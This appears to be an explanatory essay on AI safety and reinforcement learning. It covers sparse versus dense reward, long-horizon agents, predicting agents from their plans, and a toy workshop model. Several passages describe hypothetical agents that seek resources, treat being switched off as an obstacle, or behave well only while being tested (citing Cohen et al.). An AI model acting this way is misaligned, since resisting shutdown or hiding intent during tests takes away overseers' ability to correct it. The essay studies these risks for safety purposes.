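People disagree about whether sparse reward makes agents seek resources more than dense reward does. Those who think it does argue that rewarding every step leaves an agent fewer steps to choose for itself. They often cite chess, where a program rewarded only for winning learns to take pieces, control squares and keep its own pieces mobile, all of which help it reach almost any winning position. A chatbot rated on each reply has much less use for intermediate goals like these.

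The other side draws the opposite lesson from chess. Programs have played it better than any person for many years, but they have sought advantage only within the game, so sparse reward alone evidently does not make an agent seek power in the world.

Chess and conversation differ in more than the timing of reward. A chess program can only move pieces, while a language-model agent with a bank account and internet access has many more ways to pursue a goal, whether its reward is sparse or dense. A fairer experiment would train the same agent twice in one environment that contained useful things the task did not require, such as spare tools or extra permissions. One version would receive reward for each milestone and the other only for the final result. If only the version rewarded for the final result acquired more than it needed, sparse reward would be the likely cause.

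Dense reward has its own risks, as the plain bonus for building and the agent on the ladder show. Reward can also be too sparse to be useful. An agent rewarded only once a year would probably not become capable enough to be dangerous.

### Long tasks and wanting

Some AI safety researchers base their prediction on an agent's ability instead of its reward. They argue that no plan made at the start of a six-month project can cover everything that will go wrong. An agent that still succeeds must keep returning to its target after each surprise, which looks from the outside like wanting something. On this view, success at long tasks and wanting go together almost by definition. The target need not be the one the designers intended. Natural selection, similarly, favoured people who left descendants, but people went on to invent contraception. These researchers also expect such an agent to treat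 an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle to get around.

Critics reply that a system can be good at working out how to achieve something without wanting it. A language model that keeps adapting its plans to achieve X will do the same for Y if the user changes the prompt. The dangerous case requires a goal that stays the same whatever the user asks for, and skill at long tasks is not evidence of one. Developers might also get long projects done with MONA-style approval, which does not reward the agent for how the project turns out six months later.

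Both sides expect capable agents to get around obstacles, so watching an agent do this cannot settle the dispute, and an experimenter has to change the goal. In the workshop, the experimenter could tell a language-model agent to gather as much as possible, then halfway through tell it to finish with as few builds as possible. If it stops building at once, the goal came from the prompt. If it completes the fifth build anyway, either it has a goal of its own or it treated the new instruction as an interruption to the old one. The change should come halfway through because an agent that accepts any goal at the start may still resist a change once it has begun working.

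Michael Cohen and colleagues made a similar argument in *Science* in 2024. They argue that an agent that aims to maximise its long-run reward has an incentive to stop people from withholding that reward, and may succeed if it plans far better than people do. Safety tests are unlikely to reveal this in time, because such an agent would have reason to behave well while being tested. They propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and control the resources needed to build them.

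The argument assumes that the agent pursues reward, or some other long-term goal. Turner had questioned the part about reward in a 2022 essay, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, which need not make the agent want reward. A workshop agent that builds from habit earns 45 without pursuing reward, so it would have no reason to tamper with the counter. The objection is less convincing for an agent trained on thousands of different tasks. Reward may be the only thing those tasks have in common, so an agent that does well on all of them is more likely to pursue reward itself. Varied training, the remedy for hoarding keys, could then encourage a different unintended goal.

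### Reading the plan

An experimenter can also predict behaviour by examining the trained agent itself, rather than its training conditions. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) asked whether this is easier with agents that plan. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban. MuZero and a similar program called Thinker plan explicitly, DRC shows signs of internal plans, and IMPALA is an ordinary actor–critic agent.

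A separate network then predicted each agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted only if all five were correct. For MuZero, the network was right 40% of the time when given only the board and the agent's current action, and 87% of the time when also given the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The internal activity of DRC and IMPALA improved predictions only moderately, perhaps because nobody had translated it into moves.

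For the two agents without explicit plans, Chung and colleagues also simulated the agent playing five steps ahead in a learned model of the game and gave the result to the predicting network. This worked even better than using MuZero's plans, because the model was almost perfect. They then made accurate modelling harder by shrinking the model, cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions at random, or displaying the agent slightly away from its true position. Prediction accuracy generally fell less with explicit plans than with simulation. A plan still shows what the agent intends when the model behind it is somewhat wrong, whereas a simulated agent in an inaccurate model may face situations it has never seen and behave oddly.

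The researchers also tried to predict whether an agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five moves. The internal activity of DRC and IMPALA did not help with this prediction. The square had no effect on reward, so the agents probably did not represent it. This is a drawback for safety, since people may want to predict side effects that the reward leaves out.

So planning makes an agent easier to predict if someone can read the plan. The evidence for this covers five moves in a puzzle. An agent on a month-long project revises its plans many times, so today's plan may be little help in predicting what it will do in the third week.

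### Predictions for the workshop

In the workshop, the training conditions give exact predictions for an agent that has learned the best action in every state. The table shows when an agent that arrives with nothing built should build five times before gathering:

| Steps left | Payment for each gather at once | Whole total paid at closing time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Builds if γ is above 0.81 | Builds at any γ above 0 |
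| 10 | Builds if γ is above 0.87 | Builds at any γ above 0 |
| 8 | Builds if γ is above 0.96 | Builds at any γ above 0 |
| 7 or fewer | Gathers | Gathers |

With ten steps left, let $G$ be the discounted value of five gathers at a reward of 1 each. Gathering throughout is worth $G + \gamma^5 G$, because the second five gathers come five steps later. Building first is worth $3\gamma^5 G$. Building is better if $3\gamma^5 > 1 + \gamma^5$, or $\gamma^5 > 1/2$, which means $\gamma$ must be above about 0.87. The agent has to be more patient for building to be worthwhile as closing time approaches, unless it is paid at closing time, in which case patience makes no difference.

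Two more facts about the training can make these predictions wrong, and neither can be read from the reward or the discount factor. An agent that never discovered the higher reward in training gathers in every row, and one that always started with 20 steps left may build in every row.

Even if we know all of this, we can't be sure what the agent will do if the machine stops working after training ends. Suppose five builds no longer raise the reward for gathering, the sign still shows 3, and the agent gets no further training. An agent that builds from habit will build five times, gather 15 times and earn 15. An agent that plans with what it learned in training will do the same on its first visit, because its model still predicts a reward of 3. If it can see what each gather brings and remembers it, it may gather from the start on the next visit and earn 20. An agent that has come to treat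 building as a goal in itself, like the one that collected keys, might build until closing time and earn nothing. Another might take the low reward to mean that it has not built enough, and build a few more times.

All these agents could have earned 45 in every training episode, with the same payment timing, discount factor and number of steps. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to break the machine and watch the agents over more than one visit.
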